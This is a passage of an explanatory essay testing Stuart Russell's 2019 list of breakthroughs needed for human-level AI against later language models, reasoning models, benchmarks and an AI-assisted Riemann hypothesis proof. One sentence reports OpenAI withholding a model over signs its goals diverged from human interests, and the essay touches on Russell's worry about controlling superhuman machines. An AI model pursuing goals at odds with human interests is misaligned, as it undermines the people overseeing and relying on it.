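# Stuart Russell's list of conceptual breakthroughs needed for human-level AI

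## Russell's argument that more data and computing power would not be enough

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's standard textbooks, with Peter Norvig. According to the World Economic Forum's short biography *Stuart Russell*, he also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. In 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He proposes machines that pursue human preferences while staying uncertain what those preferences are, so that they defer to people and let themselves be switched off.

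Chapter 3 of the book discusses how far away human-level AI is and what stands in the way. Human-level AI, which Russell also calls general-purpose AI, is a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Russell argued that reaching it would take four conceptual breakthroughs, meaning new ideas about how to build intelligence, and that more engineers, more data and bigger computers would not be enough (p. 78). Technology companies have since bet a great deal of money on something close to the opposite view.

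### The argument of 2019

People often ask Russell when superintelligent AI (AI well beyond human ability) will arrive, and he usually declines to say (p. 76). Earlier forecasters did badly. In 1960 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. There is also no single point at which machines will overtake people, because they will do so in one area after another. The date also depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

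Russell's argument against relying on bigger computers starts with the charts on which some futurists plot computing power against the brains of insects, mice and humans. He calls these charts meaningless, because "faster machines just give you the wrong answer more quickly" (p. 78). This is plainly true of a fixed program. A payroll program with a mistake in its tax table, for example, prints wrong payslips on any chip. It is much less obvious for a program that learns, since more computing power lets it learn from more data and so changes its answers. A good part of the later dispute is about this difference between fixed programs and programs that learn.

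Russell then imagines AI's leading experts working as one team, with unlimited resources, to combine all the best ideas of the day into a single system. He predicts that the system would fail. It would not understand what was going on, could not predict the consequences of its own actions and would not know what people wanted, so it would do "ridiculously stupid things". Most of the argument rests on this prediction, which nobody had tested. It was Russell's judgement, based on a very good knowledge of the methods of 2019.

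Russell then argues that researchers can tell which problems remain by understanding how the imagined system would fail, because each kind of failure points to a missing idea. But a system may misread a situation either because it lacks the right idea or because it has had too little data about the world, and the two failures can look the same from the outside.

The diagnosis gives four problems:

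1. Language and common sense: a machine would have to understand text well enough to build up knowledge from it, including the everyday facts that writers leave out.
2. Cumulative learning of concepts and theories: it would have to use what it knows to learn more, and invent new concepts on which later learning can build.
3. Discovering actions: it would have to work out for itself high-level actions, long series of small steps that a planner can treat as one unit, such as buying a plane ticket.
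4. Managing mental activity: it would have to choose which computation to do next, and when to stop thinking and act.

Russell says there may be more problems after these, "but not very many more" (p. 78). At the end of the list he imagines a system with all four breakthroughs in place and finds it "not obvious that anything else of great significance is missing" (pp. 92–93). He limits that judgment to systems that are effective in achieving their objectives, and adds that the only way to be sure is to build one and see. The list therefore covers what would make a machine competent, and Russell discusses whether such a machine would be safe in the rest of the book.

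Russell's wording also varied. In an interview about the book, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, the third item becomes "reasoning and planning over long time scales", and Russell moves it to the end and calls it the most important. This is a looser demand than the book's, which is for the discovery of high-level actions. Russell presents that discovery as the way to achieve long-range planning, but a machine might plan far ahead using actions it had picked up from human writing. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council (2020) that people have "a whole panoply of intellectual tools" that nobody yet knew how to give to machines, which sounds like more than the four items on his list.

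Russell writes that the discovery of high-level actions could come at any moment, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way" (p. 90), so a breakthrough in his sense can be a new combination of existing ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the team of experts who combine every good idea and fail, unless finding the right combination is itself the discovery. Counting new combinations as breakthroughs also makes it harder to say afterwards whether a given advance was one.

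### Breathing space

Russell is "fairly confident that we have some breathing space" because superintelligence requires several major breakthroughs (p. 78). He compares AI with nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, declared it impossible to extract energy from atoms. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If superintelligence were one such idea away, Russell writes, it could arrive quite suddenly and people would soon be unable to control it.

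The same story is why Russell is alarmed, since any one of the breakthroughs could come overnight. The time left before human-level AI also depends on the breakthroughs coming separately. A single idea that supplied two or three of them would eliminate most of that time.

To show how hard these breakthroughs are to predict, Russell quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. McCarthy thought it would take between five and 500 years. At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell suggested, off the record, that superintelligent AI would probably arrive within his children's lifetime. Within two hours the *Daily Telegraph* had published a story about it, with pictures of Terminator robots. In the book he puts his timeline at "say, eighty years" and calls it considerably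 more conservative than that of the typical AI researcher (p. 77). In the surveys he cites, most researchers expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. His estimate is for superintelligence and theirs is for human-level AI, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks.

### Two readings of the list

Russell's list can be read as making two separate claims, and he held both. The first is that human-level AI must have the abilities on the list. The second is that the methods known in 2019 could not supply those abilities at any scale.

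Suppose engineers take a language program from 2019, change only its size and the amount of text it learns from, and find that it now understands English as well as an educated adult. The method reading would then be false for language, because the old method was enough. The capability reading would be unaffected, because human-level AI would still have to understand language. But if a machine could do every human intellectual task without ever inventing a concept, the capability reading would be false for concept invention, whatever method the machine's builders had used.

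Testing the list therefore requires knowing whether machines now have each ability and what was needed to give it to them. The second question is much harder to answer.

### Language models and reasoning models

Most of the evidence comes from large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable settings. In training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the settings slightly so that the piece that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over a very large amount of text, then train the model further to follow instructions and be useful.

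In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell dated the first language model to 1913. He said that people had thought of such models as a way to guess the next word, as a phone keyboard does, and that nobody had regarded them as a basis for intelligence.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it tries and making it more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The technique was already established in 2019, and Russell mentions it in the chapter (p. 89).

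A reasoning model combines the two. Developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as in mathematics or programming, let it write out its working at length, and reward it when the final answer is right. Habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that has stalled, become more common. Russell described these models to Handelsblatt a little differently, as language models combined with classical algorithms that systematically go through many possible steps of thought. His description gives search a larger role than the usual account does, in which the model tries out approaches within its own written working.

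Both ingredients of reasoning models existed when Russell wrote his list. Whether combining them counts as a conceptual breakthrough depends on how much weight one gives his remark about putting existing ideas together in the right way. A defender of Russell can call reasoning models a new idea, while a believer in scaling can call them more of the same. Scaling means improving a model by making it larger and giving it more data and computing power, without changing its basic design.

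### The case for scale

In the year the book came out, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that, over the history of AI, general methods that use growing computing power had outperformed methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. Econlib's summary gives the example of computer vision, where programmers once hand-designed the steps for detecting edges and shapes. Neural networks that learned their own visual patterns replaced this work once researchers could train them at scale.

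Sutton's bitter lesson is a better argument against hand-built solutions to Russell's four problems than against the need for new ideas. It suggests that a general learner, made big enough, will acquire common sense and form concepts without anyone having to work out how these abilities operate. But Sutton's claim is about which methods are worth having, and someone still has to invent a method that scales.

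In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published scaling laws that quantified how much language models improve with more data and computing power. They trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, roughly how badly they predicted the next piece of text on average. The loss fell smoothly as model size, data and computing power grew, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's shape mattered little within a wide range. When computing power C was used as efficiently as possible, the loss was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05). At that rate, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computing power.

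This directly answers the line about wrong answers arriving sooner. With a learning system, more computing power produced better answers, by an amount that researchers could predict. The same formula also shows that the improvement requires a large increase in computing power. But it describes prediction error, so it does not establish which abilities appear as the error falls, or whether some never do.

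In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated how much of the progress in language models came from scale and how much from better methods, using more than 200 evaluations of models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months. At that rate, four years of better methods have the same effect as a 64-fold increase in computing power. Growth in computing power still contributed more to the overall improvement.

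That estimate gives some support to those who believe in scale. But "better methods" includes many small efficiency gains in training as well as any deep new ideas, so the share credited to methods does not measure the number of breakthroughs. The data also end before reasoning models appeared, and the debate about new ideas is now most active around those models.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner best known for his work on neural networks, expects AI progress to continue. In *We could hit a wall* (2026), he calls a stall "a minority scenario". His prediction is weaker than the claim that scale alone will produce that progress. The same article reports the pessimists' view that investors are backing an outcome that will not happen without further breakthroughs.

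### Russell's replies

Language models did not change Russell's view that more data and computing power would not be enough. In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, he described them to CNN (2023) as one step towards general-purpose AI. He was blunter in early 2026, saying "I've never really bought into this scaling argument" in *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a news report from the weeks before that year's AI summit in India.

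He explained his reasons in more detail in February 2026 to Anirudh Suri, in *AI Futures*, a podcast series made for the summit. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a written summary of the conversation, Russell's main complaint is that since 2012 the field has done almost nothing but train circuits, even though programs are far more expressive. A circuit here is a fixed network that a signal passes through once, while a program can loop and reuse its own parts. For example, a program can add two numbers of any length with a few lines that it repeats for each digit. A circuit needs separate machinery for every digit position, so it fails on numbers with more digits than it was built to handle.

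Russell's complaint fits a single step of a language model better than it fits the whole system. The model produces each piece of text in one pass through a fixed network, then takes its own output as input and runs again. A reasoning model may do this many thousands of times before it answers. It can also write and run an ordinary program. The whole system therefore has loops, even if the trained network has none. The complaint still applies to learning, because training adjusts a circuit, and that may be a very wasteful way to acquire a rule that a short program could state.

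Russell also complains about this waste. In the Stellar Moments summary, he says that a current AI system might need four or five billion examples to learn something a person learns from four or five. This is more a figure of speech than a measurement, and it compares a person who already knows a great deal with a network that starts from nothing. He likens the industry to people who see a steam generator the size of a living room and decide to keep building bigger ones until they have a gigawatt power station. He concludes that several major breakthroughs are still needed, as he also thought in 2019.

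Russell has become less specific about which breakthroughs are needed. He told Handelsblatt that reasoning models are closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for human-level AI) than plain language models are, but probably not enough, and that the field needs new ideas. When the interviewer asked which ideas, he declined to say. His gut feeling was a 25 percent chance that the breakthroughs arrive before the investment bubble bursts. Anyone can check his 2019 list against later machines because it named specific gaps, which isn't possible with his 2026 forecast.

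Russell also remains alarmed. He considers the 25 percent case worse in some ways, because it would bring machines more powerful than people with no known way to control them. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that in October 2026 he called for compulsory state certification of models before they reach the market, after OpenAI decided not to release a model because of signs that the model's goals did not match human interests.

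A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found by working with the company's language model, Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Any defence of Russell's list now has to accept that these systems are capable of long and original reasoning. The method reading is harder to judge, because Claude is not simply a larger version of a 2019 language model, and the proof alone does not show how much of its skill came from scale and how much from later ideas.

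## Language and common sense

Russell puts language first because most of what people know comes from other people, in words (p. 79). Some of this knowledge is plain fact, such as the density of copper, but much of it is in the words themselves. "Copper" refers to atoms that have a lot in common, so anyone who has the word can learn copper's melting point, conductivity and uses. Russell contrasts "copper" with "arglebarglium", his made-up name for an equally large collection of atoms chosen at random from across the universe. There is almost nothing to say about arglebarglium. A creature whose words were all like this would never find the regularities it needed to predict anything.

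People took tens of thousands of years to learn which groupings are worth naming. Russell thought it impractical for a machine to rediscover all this from raw sensory data. A machine that could really read would get the results at once.

### The circle of reading and knowledge

The difficulty is that reading requires knowledge, which mostly comes from reading (p. 81). Russell's example is a question from a science test for fourth graders, who are nine or ten years old, about which surface would be best for a roller-skate race: gravel, sand, blacktop or grass (p. 80). A reader has to know, without being told, that people will be wearing the skates and that the "surface" is what they skate on rather than what the spectators sit on.

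One possible solution is for a program to read easy text, pick up a few facts and use them to read harder text. Russell thought this idea was basically right, but in practice the process tended to make programs worse at reading. A program that misreads a sentence stores a false fact, which then makes it misread other sentences.

NELL (Never-Ending Language Learning), a project at Carnegie Mellon University, had this problem. Between 2010 and 2018 it gathered over 120 million beliefs from English web pages. Some were right, such as that the Maple Leafs play hockey, but NELL had confidence in only 3 percent of its beliefs. Human experts regularly had to remove nonsense, including the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

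Russell suspected that fixing this would take a combination of improvements rather than a single breakthrough (pp. 81–82). He expected engineers to supply a lot of knowledge by hand to get the process started. He also expected them to find richer ways to represent facts, including causes and other people's beliefs, and better ways to handle uncertainty about what words and sentences mean.

### How next-word prediction got round the circle

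Language models got round the circle of needing knowledge to read and needing to read to gain knowledge, and they did so without extracting facts one at a time. NELL had to work out what a sentence meant before it could learn from it. A language model only has to predict the next word, and the text supplies the right answer. If the model gave that word a probability p, its error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows very large as p approaches zero. An untrained model can start immediately. Its early mistakes do little lasting harm because training on more text corrects them, whereas NELL stored its mistakes as beliefs, which caused more errors in its later reading.

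*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, describes how the text language models generate improves as they use more of the preceding words. A model that only counts pairs of words captures that "happy birthday" is more common than "happy under", but its text hardly looks like English. A model that uses three preceding words can write fairly grammatical sentences that make no sense together. ChatGPT used about 3,000 preceding words, and Russell called its output "extraordinarily coherent".

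With that much context, further gains depend on knowledge of the world. After "The electrician cut through the cable and exposed the", grammar allows thousands of next words, but knowledge of wiring makes "copper" one of the likelier ones. Training on any sentence about copper adjusts the same network, so what the model learns from a plumbing manual can help it with a chemistry textbook.

Models learn common sense in the same way. Hardly anyone writes that gravel is a bad surface for a roller-skate race, but people do write about wheels catching on stones and about smooth new asphalt. A model that has learned the connection predicts those passages better and can then learn more from the next difficult text it reads. Russell hoped for this kind of cumulative learning, though each step here is very small.

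Most of Russell's proposed remedies turned out to be unnecessary. Researchers built language models without entering a stock of starter facts by hand or designing a richer way to represent facts. He came closest on uncertainty, since a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations and never has to settle on one reading of a sentence. Training also rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, a problem Russell would have recognised from NELL.

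The core method was already known when the book came out. OpenAI had released GPT-2, a language model of this kind, in February 2019. In his testimony, Russell compared ChatGPT with older language models and wrote, "What has changed is the scale of the models." Developers also trained the later models on conversations and human ratings, so scale was not the only change. But the method reading looks weak for language, whether or not Russell is right in general that more data and computing power would not be enough.

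### The school science test

The roller-skate question comes from Russell's discussion of Project Aristo, the Allen Institute for AI's attempt to build a program that could pass school science exams. In September 2019, weeks before his book appeared, the project announced that it had largely succeeded. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6 percent on New York's eighth-grade exam and over 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one. The best system of 2016 scored 59.3 percent on an eighth-grade exam. Aristo also averaged 92.8 percent on three recent fourth-grade exams, the level of the roller-skate question.

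These scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, roughly a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Two tests suggest that the system did not earn them mainly by exploiting clues in the answer options. When the researchers showed a retrained version only the answer options, it scored 38 percent, against about 25 percent for guessing. When they doubled the number of options, choosing the extra ones to fool the system, its scores fell by only about 10 percent.

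Aristo combined eight different solvers, some of which searched for matching sentences or reasoned over extracted facts. The two that contributed the most were built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in missing words. Known methods were therefore already solving part of what Russell presented as an open problem when his book went on sale.

Aristo's understanding was patchy, though. Clark and colleagues gave it simple puzzles of kinds it had not been trained on. It scored 94 percent on those that depended on the word "not", but only 6 percent on those that asked how many objects someone was holding, which a child who could explain what happens to the particles in melting iron would be able to answer.

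### The Watergate test

Russell's other test is much harder. He imagined giving a machine everything written by the end of 1973 and asking it to predict the outcome of the move to impeach President Nixon and explain its answer (p. 80). He considered this well beyond the technology of the time.

Today's models can't take the test fairly, because they have read that Nixon resigned in August 1974. Telling them to forget it doesn't work. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training data ended and some afterwards. The models did better on events they could have read about, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap, or 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. The models' written reasoning usually didn't mention later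 events, so an examiner could not have caught the problem by reading it.

The nearest fair test asks about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench does this, and Epoch AI points out that a model cannot have seen the answers in training. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

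However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. On questions drawn from prediction markets, the systems also receive the current market price, so they can use other people's judgement. Dominus (2026) reports in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price.

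Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a contest that avoids the frozen score by having people and machines forecast during the same season. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been about 20 points.

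Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he had changed his mind and thought they were close to doing so.

This is good evidence that machines can now read the news and judge what is likely to happen about as well as skilled people. However, the contests score only probabilities, and Russell also wanted an explanation drawn from a huge number of documents.

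A model trained only on text from before 1974 could take his test directly. Researchers have built models with even earlier cutoffs, but they are weak. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) written before 1931. It predicted descriptions of later events less accurately, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's output expresses doubt that there will be a second world war. Yet Levine and colleagues found that the model had learned some details of that war from documents that were wrongly dated or edited later.

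Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested talkie alongside their own model, which was trained only on text from 1700 to 1913. Talkie correctly answered 55.8 percent of a set of easy school science questions, and their model answered 43.3 percent. When asked about historical events from before its cutoff, talkie gave the right year and a correct account only 34.5 percent of the time, and neither model is close to being able to assess an impeachment.

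A narrower experiment worked better. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) took a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995, adapted it to company earnings calls up to 2023, and used it to predict which words executives would say on calls in 2025 and 2026, based on each firm's two previous calls. Adding the model's forecasts to the betting market's price a week before the call reduced the price's error by 2.3 percent. The gain is small, but the model had extracted information from the documents that the market price did not reflect, and it could not have seen the answers beforehand.

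### Easy questions

Questions that almost anyone can answer should be the clearest test of common sense. SimpleBench has over 200 such questions, many with a trick in the wording. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The SimpleBench site's statement that people outperform every model tested is now struck out.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a broader set of 544 questions that are easy for people, written around examples that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. This drop matters more than the high scores because a person who can answer one of these questions can generally answer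 it again with the details changed.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. One task is to look at a picture of several coffee mugs and count how many in front have no steam rising from them. Models do far worse on pictures that a person has to scan piece by piece. On *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks like counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1 percent and the best of six leading models scored 10.6 percent.

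These failures are weak evidence against the models' grasp of language, but they are still a problem for human-level AI. Russell's four problems do not include visual perception, though he allowed that there might be a few more.

### Is there a model of the world behind the words?

In his Senate testimony, Russell suggested that ChatGPT, despite its good answers, might not be answering questions in the usual sense, which involves consulting a coherent internal model of the world and putting the result into words. As evidence he cited hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, and contradictions. For example, one ChatGPT answer was that an elephant is bigger than a cat, and the next was that neither is bigger than the other. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, since nobody understood how ChatGPT worked internally.

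Researchers can now see a little of what happens inside a language model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, which the prompt had not mentioned, and this activity led the model to "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In this case, at least, the model was combining two pieces of knowledge about the world, but the researchers' methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

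Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result the same year. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The network was small and trained only on orbital data, so the result doesn't directly apply to large language models. But it does show that a network can make good predictions without having learned a coherent model of what it predicts.

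Hallucinations are weaker evidence for Russell's doubt than they seemed in 2023. Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that models make things up partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing raises scores. On one test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75 percent of the time. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, got 26 percent wrong, and got nearly as many right as o4-mini. Like a student guessing in an exam, a model that guesses may still understand the subject. The contradictions are harder to explain this way, and the consistency scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that a milder form of the elephant problem remains.

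After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, a commenter on an online forum asked whether language could already be removed from Russell's list, leaving cumulative learning, the discovery of new actions and the management of mental activity. The commenter cited GPT-3's ability to do simple arithmetic, which was weak evidence, but the suggestion has held up well for written language.

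## Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

On 14 September 2015, the LIGO observatory's detectors in Washington State and Louisiana picked up a gravitational wave, a ripple in space, from two black holes that had merged 1.4 billion years earlier. The wave stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 2.5 sextillion, enough to change the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun by the width of a human hair. LIGO's scientists could recognise the wave because they had used Einstein's general theory of relativity to calculate its shape in advance (p. 82).

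Russell begins his discussion of the second problem with this story because the detection depended on so much earlier knowledge. Einstein built on Newton's concepts of mass and force, and Newton built on Galileo's work. The lasers and computers in the detectors relied on quantum mechanics, which built on the concept of the electron.

Russell then considers whether a learning program could instead take in every sensation that every human has ever had and produce the hypothesis that two black holes merged. He calls this the purely data-driven view of learning and writes that "it cannot be done" (p. 83). He offers no proof, but argues that nobody has thought of a plausible way to do it except in stages, each using the knowledge gained in the one before.

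### Learning from the written record

Language models learn from text in which people already use concepts such as "mass", "electron" and "black hole", along with explanations and worked problems. A model that can explain gravitational waves learned these concepts from human writing, so it doesn't show that a network could have found them in raw sensory data, which Russell ruled out.

But Russell seems to have missed how easily a network could acquire existing concepts and theories. He wrote that deep learning systems were mostly data-driven, and that engineers could at best "wire in" weak forms of prior knowledge through the network's structure (p. 84). A language model gets prior knowledge from its data, which is much the same material that scientists start from. Russell came close to this idea when he pointed out that later scientists had only their predecessors' books and papers, and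 never their sensory experiences (p. 83).

His claim about sensory data may therefore be true but matter less for human-level AI than he thought. A machine that can read about past discoveries in physics doesn't have to repeat them, though it does have to be able to make new ones.

### Choosing what is relevant

Russell argued that adding to knowledge takes two abilities that machines lacked. One is deciding which facts are relevant to a new problem. For example, the baseball schedule helps predict traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge but not the size of a gravitational wave, which depends on the masses of the black holes (p. 84). People usually made this choice before a learning program started work, and Russell argued that an intelligent machine would have to make it for itself.

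Russell borrows the term "overhypothesis" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman for background knowledge that tells a learner which hypotheses are worth considering. In predicting traffic on a bridge, the overhypothesis is that factors such as the day of the week, the weather, holidays and accidents can matter. Without it, a learner choosing five facts from a thousand has over eight trillion possible combinations, many of which will match past traffic by coincidence. If background knowledge cuts the thousand facts to twenty, only 15,504 combinations are left.

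Language models are good at choosing which inputs to use for a prediction when the problem is familiar. In *LLM-Select* (2024), Daniel Jeong, Zachary Lipton and Pradeep Ravikumar gave models the names of possible inputs and a description of what to predict, but none of the data. The best models chose inputs about as well as standard statistical methods that used the data.

Applying a known theory is harder when nobody says what the problem is about. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 450 positions of a planet orbiting the Sun. For ten of the positions, they also gave the strength of the gravitational force on the planet, without saying what the numbers meant. Newton's law of gravitation was certainly in all three models' training data, yet most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. The test was small, and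 bad arithmetic may explain some of the errors, since the models had to produce hundreds of numbers.

Newer models can do something similar in a laboratory setting. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test in which an AI agent has to work out how well an unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator and a few experiments. In some cases the simulator leaves out a real effect, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides, and the agent has to discover it. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did this reliably at their default settings. They detected that they were considering too few hypotheses, which is a good part of what Russell wanted. However, physicists already knew about all the missing effects.

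### Inventing concepts

The other ability, which Russell thought was perhaps more important, is inventing new concepts. His example is a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play (p. 86). Players usually move one or two pieces, but the robot sees them move three or four after rolls of 1-1, 2-2 and so on up to 6-6. It could store these six rolls as a list, or it could define a new concept, "doubles", for any roll in which the two dice are equal.

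The new concept makes the theory shorter. If three rules depended on these rolls, the robot would need one definition and three short rules instead of 18 separate cases. The concept also covers 5-5 even if the robot has never seen anyone roll it, whereas a list of observed rolls would leave it out.

In 2019, programs could already do this in simple cases by trying out possible definitions and keeping those that made a theory shorter but still accurate. But the number of possible definitions grows enormously for richer theories. A program that starts with ten terms and three ways to combine any two of them can form 300 new concepts. Combining those with each other and with the original terms gives about 288,000 possibilities, and one more round gives about 250 billion. The concepts behind the LIGO detection would take far more than three rounds to build.

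Many concepts are also useless on their own. A definition of force explains very little until the program has concepts of mass and acceleration, so a program that keeps only immediately useful definitions would discard it.

Russell noted that deep learning networks trained to recognise images had found useful intermediate features, such as eyes and stripes, using very simple learning algorithms. He thought that if researchers understood how this happened, they might get machines to form scientific concepts in the same way (pp. 86–87).

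### Orbits without gravity

The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues tested whether learning to predict is enough to form a scientific concept. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation, but it did not predict the forces on the planets well.

Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had formed anything like this concept, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. The researchers trained it further on some correct forces and had it predict the rest. They then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions.

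The researchers did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple program that was directly given the masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible. The network seemed to have learned shortcuts that predicted orbits well but were useless for anything else.

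*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. They had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. It never learned the accurate map of space it needed to work out distances.

Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that it learned to recover from small errors. When the network could use the last 100 positions, its internal activity tracked the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit. Johannes Kepler described orbits this way decades before Newton. When the network could use only the last two positions, its activity tracked the gravitational force almost exactly.

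Two positions are enough because, in Newton's physics, a planet's current position and velocity determine where it goes next, and two successive positions give both. The restriction was therefore an overhypothesis that only the immediate past matters. But it was supplied by researchers who already knew the answer. The network with the longer history made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force. Even the successful network did not produce an explicit law, and the researchers found the force in its activity because they knew to look for it.

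Large language models may form concepts in other ways, but these results support Russell's doubts about purely data-driven learning. They also suggest that a modest design change can matter more than much more data.

### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that machines can have new ideas. Before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a research version of Claude made progress on a different question about how the prime numbers are distributed. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won a Fields Medal for work on the primes, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide".

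The new ideas in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are harder to identify. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof's computer code, but no ordinary paper. Checking the code in Lean doesn't show which definitions are important and which are bookkeeping, and nobody can read 17 million lines to find out.

Five days later there was a version more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Judging by the backgammon example, good new concepts could explain the reduction, but so could the removal of a lot of repetition. Mathematicians are now studying the argument. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk about it by the mathematician Jack Thorne,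 according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Claude also had help from an expert. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So Alpöge helped decide which ideas were worth pursuing, and that is the decision an overhypothesis helps with most.

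Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a January 2026 interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that AI systems were nowhere near inventing a theory like general relativity. Claude's proof went far beyond anything AI had done in mathematics by then, but Riemann had made the conjecture in 1859.

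This distinction is reasonable, though it can understate the importance of proofs. Mathematicians have often invented important concepts while trying to prove someone else's conjecture. Mathematics is an unusually good subject for a machine that searches for ideas, because a computer can check whether a proof works. Physicists may need years of experiments to learn whether a new concept is useful.

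### Asking for a discovery the models had not read about

One direct test of invention is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and then ask it to make the discovery. Talkie and the other historical models are too weak for this test.

Epoch AI tried the same idea with powerful models and a much smaller discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on SDPO, a method from early 2026 by which a language model learns from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

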